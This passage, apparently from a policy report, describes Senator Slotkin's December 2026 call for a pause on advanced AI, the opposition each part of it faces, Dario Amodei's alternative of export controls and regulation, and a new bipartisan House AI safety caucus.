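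Slotkin first called for a pause on 6 December, in an interview that Popli (2026) published the next day in *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*. She wanted an immediate halt to development of the most advanced models, construction of new data centres and sales of powerful chips to China. She called this a matter of national security and compared AI to nuclear power, which the country had managed to limit. In *Now is the moment for action*, Slotkin (2026) wanted guardrails "Now. Not in a year or two." On the same day, Schumer told the Associated Press that AI belonged in his second group of bills.

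The three parts of her pause would face different opposition. Republicans such as Tom Cotton already want tighter limits on chips for China. A halt to data centre construction would conflict with Trump's policy, although many local voters have rejected such projects. A pause on advanced models would be the hardest to win, because it would face the same objections about China and legal authority as the Sanders and Casar bill.

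Dario Amodei doubted that China would join a pause and suggested a less drastic course. He wanted democracies to "pace the frontier" through strong regulation while slowing China down. To slow China, the United States would control chip exports, improve security at AI laboratories and act against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. He expected "an intense time for AI legislation" and said he would argue for strong guardrails at state and federal level. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who is leaving the House, responded that he did not think Congress would ever act against technology executives, because they write the rules for themselves and pay for politicians' campaigns.

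Two House Democrats, Whitesides of California and Beyer of Virginia, and a Texas Republican, Moran, are starting the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. It is an informal group of members with a shared interest, unlike the party caucus that elects a leader. According to Newsweek, it would be the first caucus in Congress specifically for the safety and security risks of advanced AI, and it would also try to keep American companies competitive.

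Whitesides rejected what he called a "false choice" between doing nothing and banning AI, which sets the group apart from Sanders and from the administration's reliance on voluntary principles. The group cannot approve a bill or demand documents, but it could help Trahan or the commission find Republican co-sponsors in the House. A bill can pass the House without Republican support, but overriding a veto would require it. Schumer will have to look elsewhere for the four Republicans he needs in the Senate.
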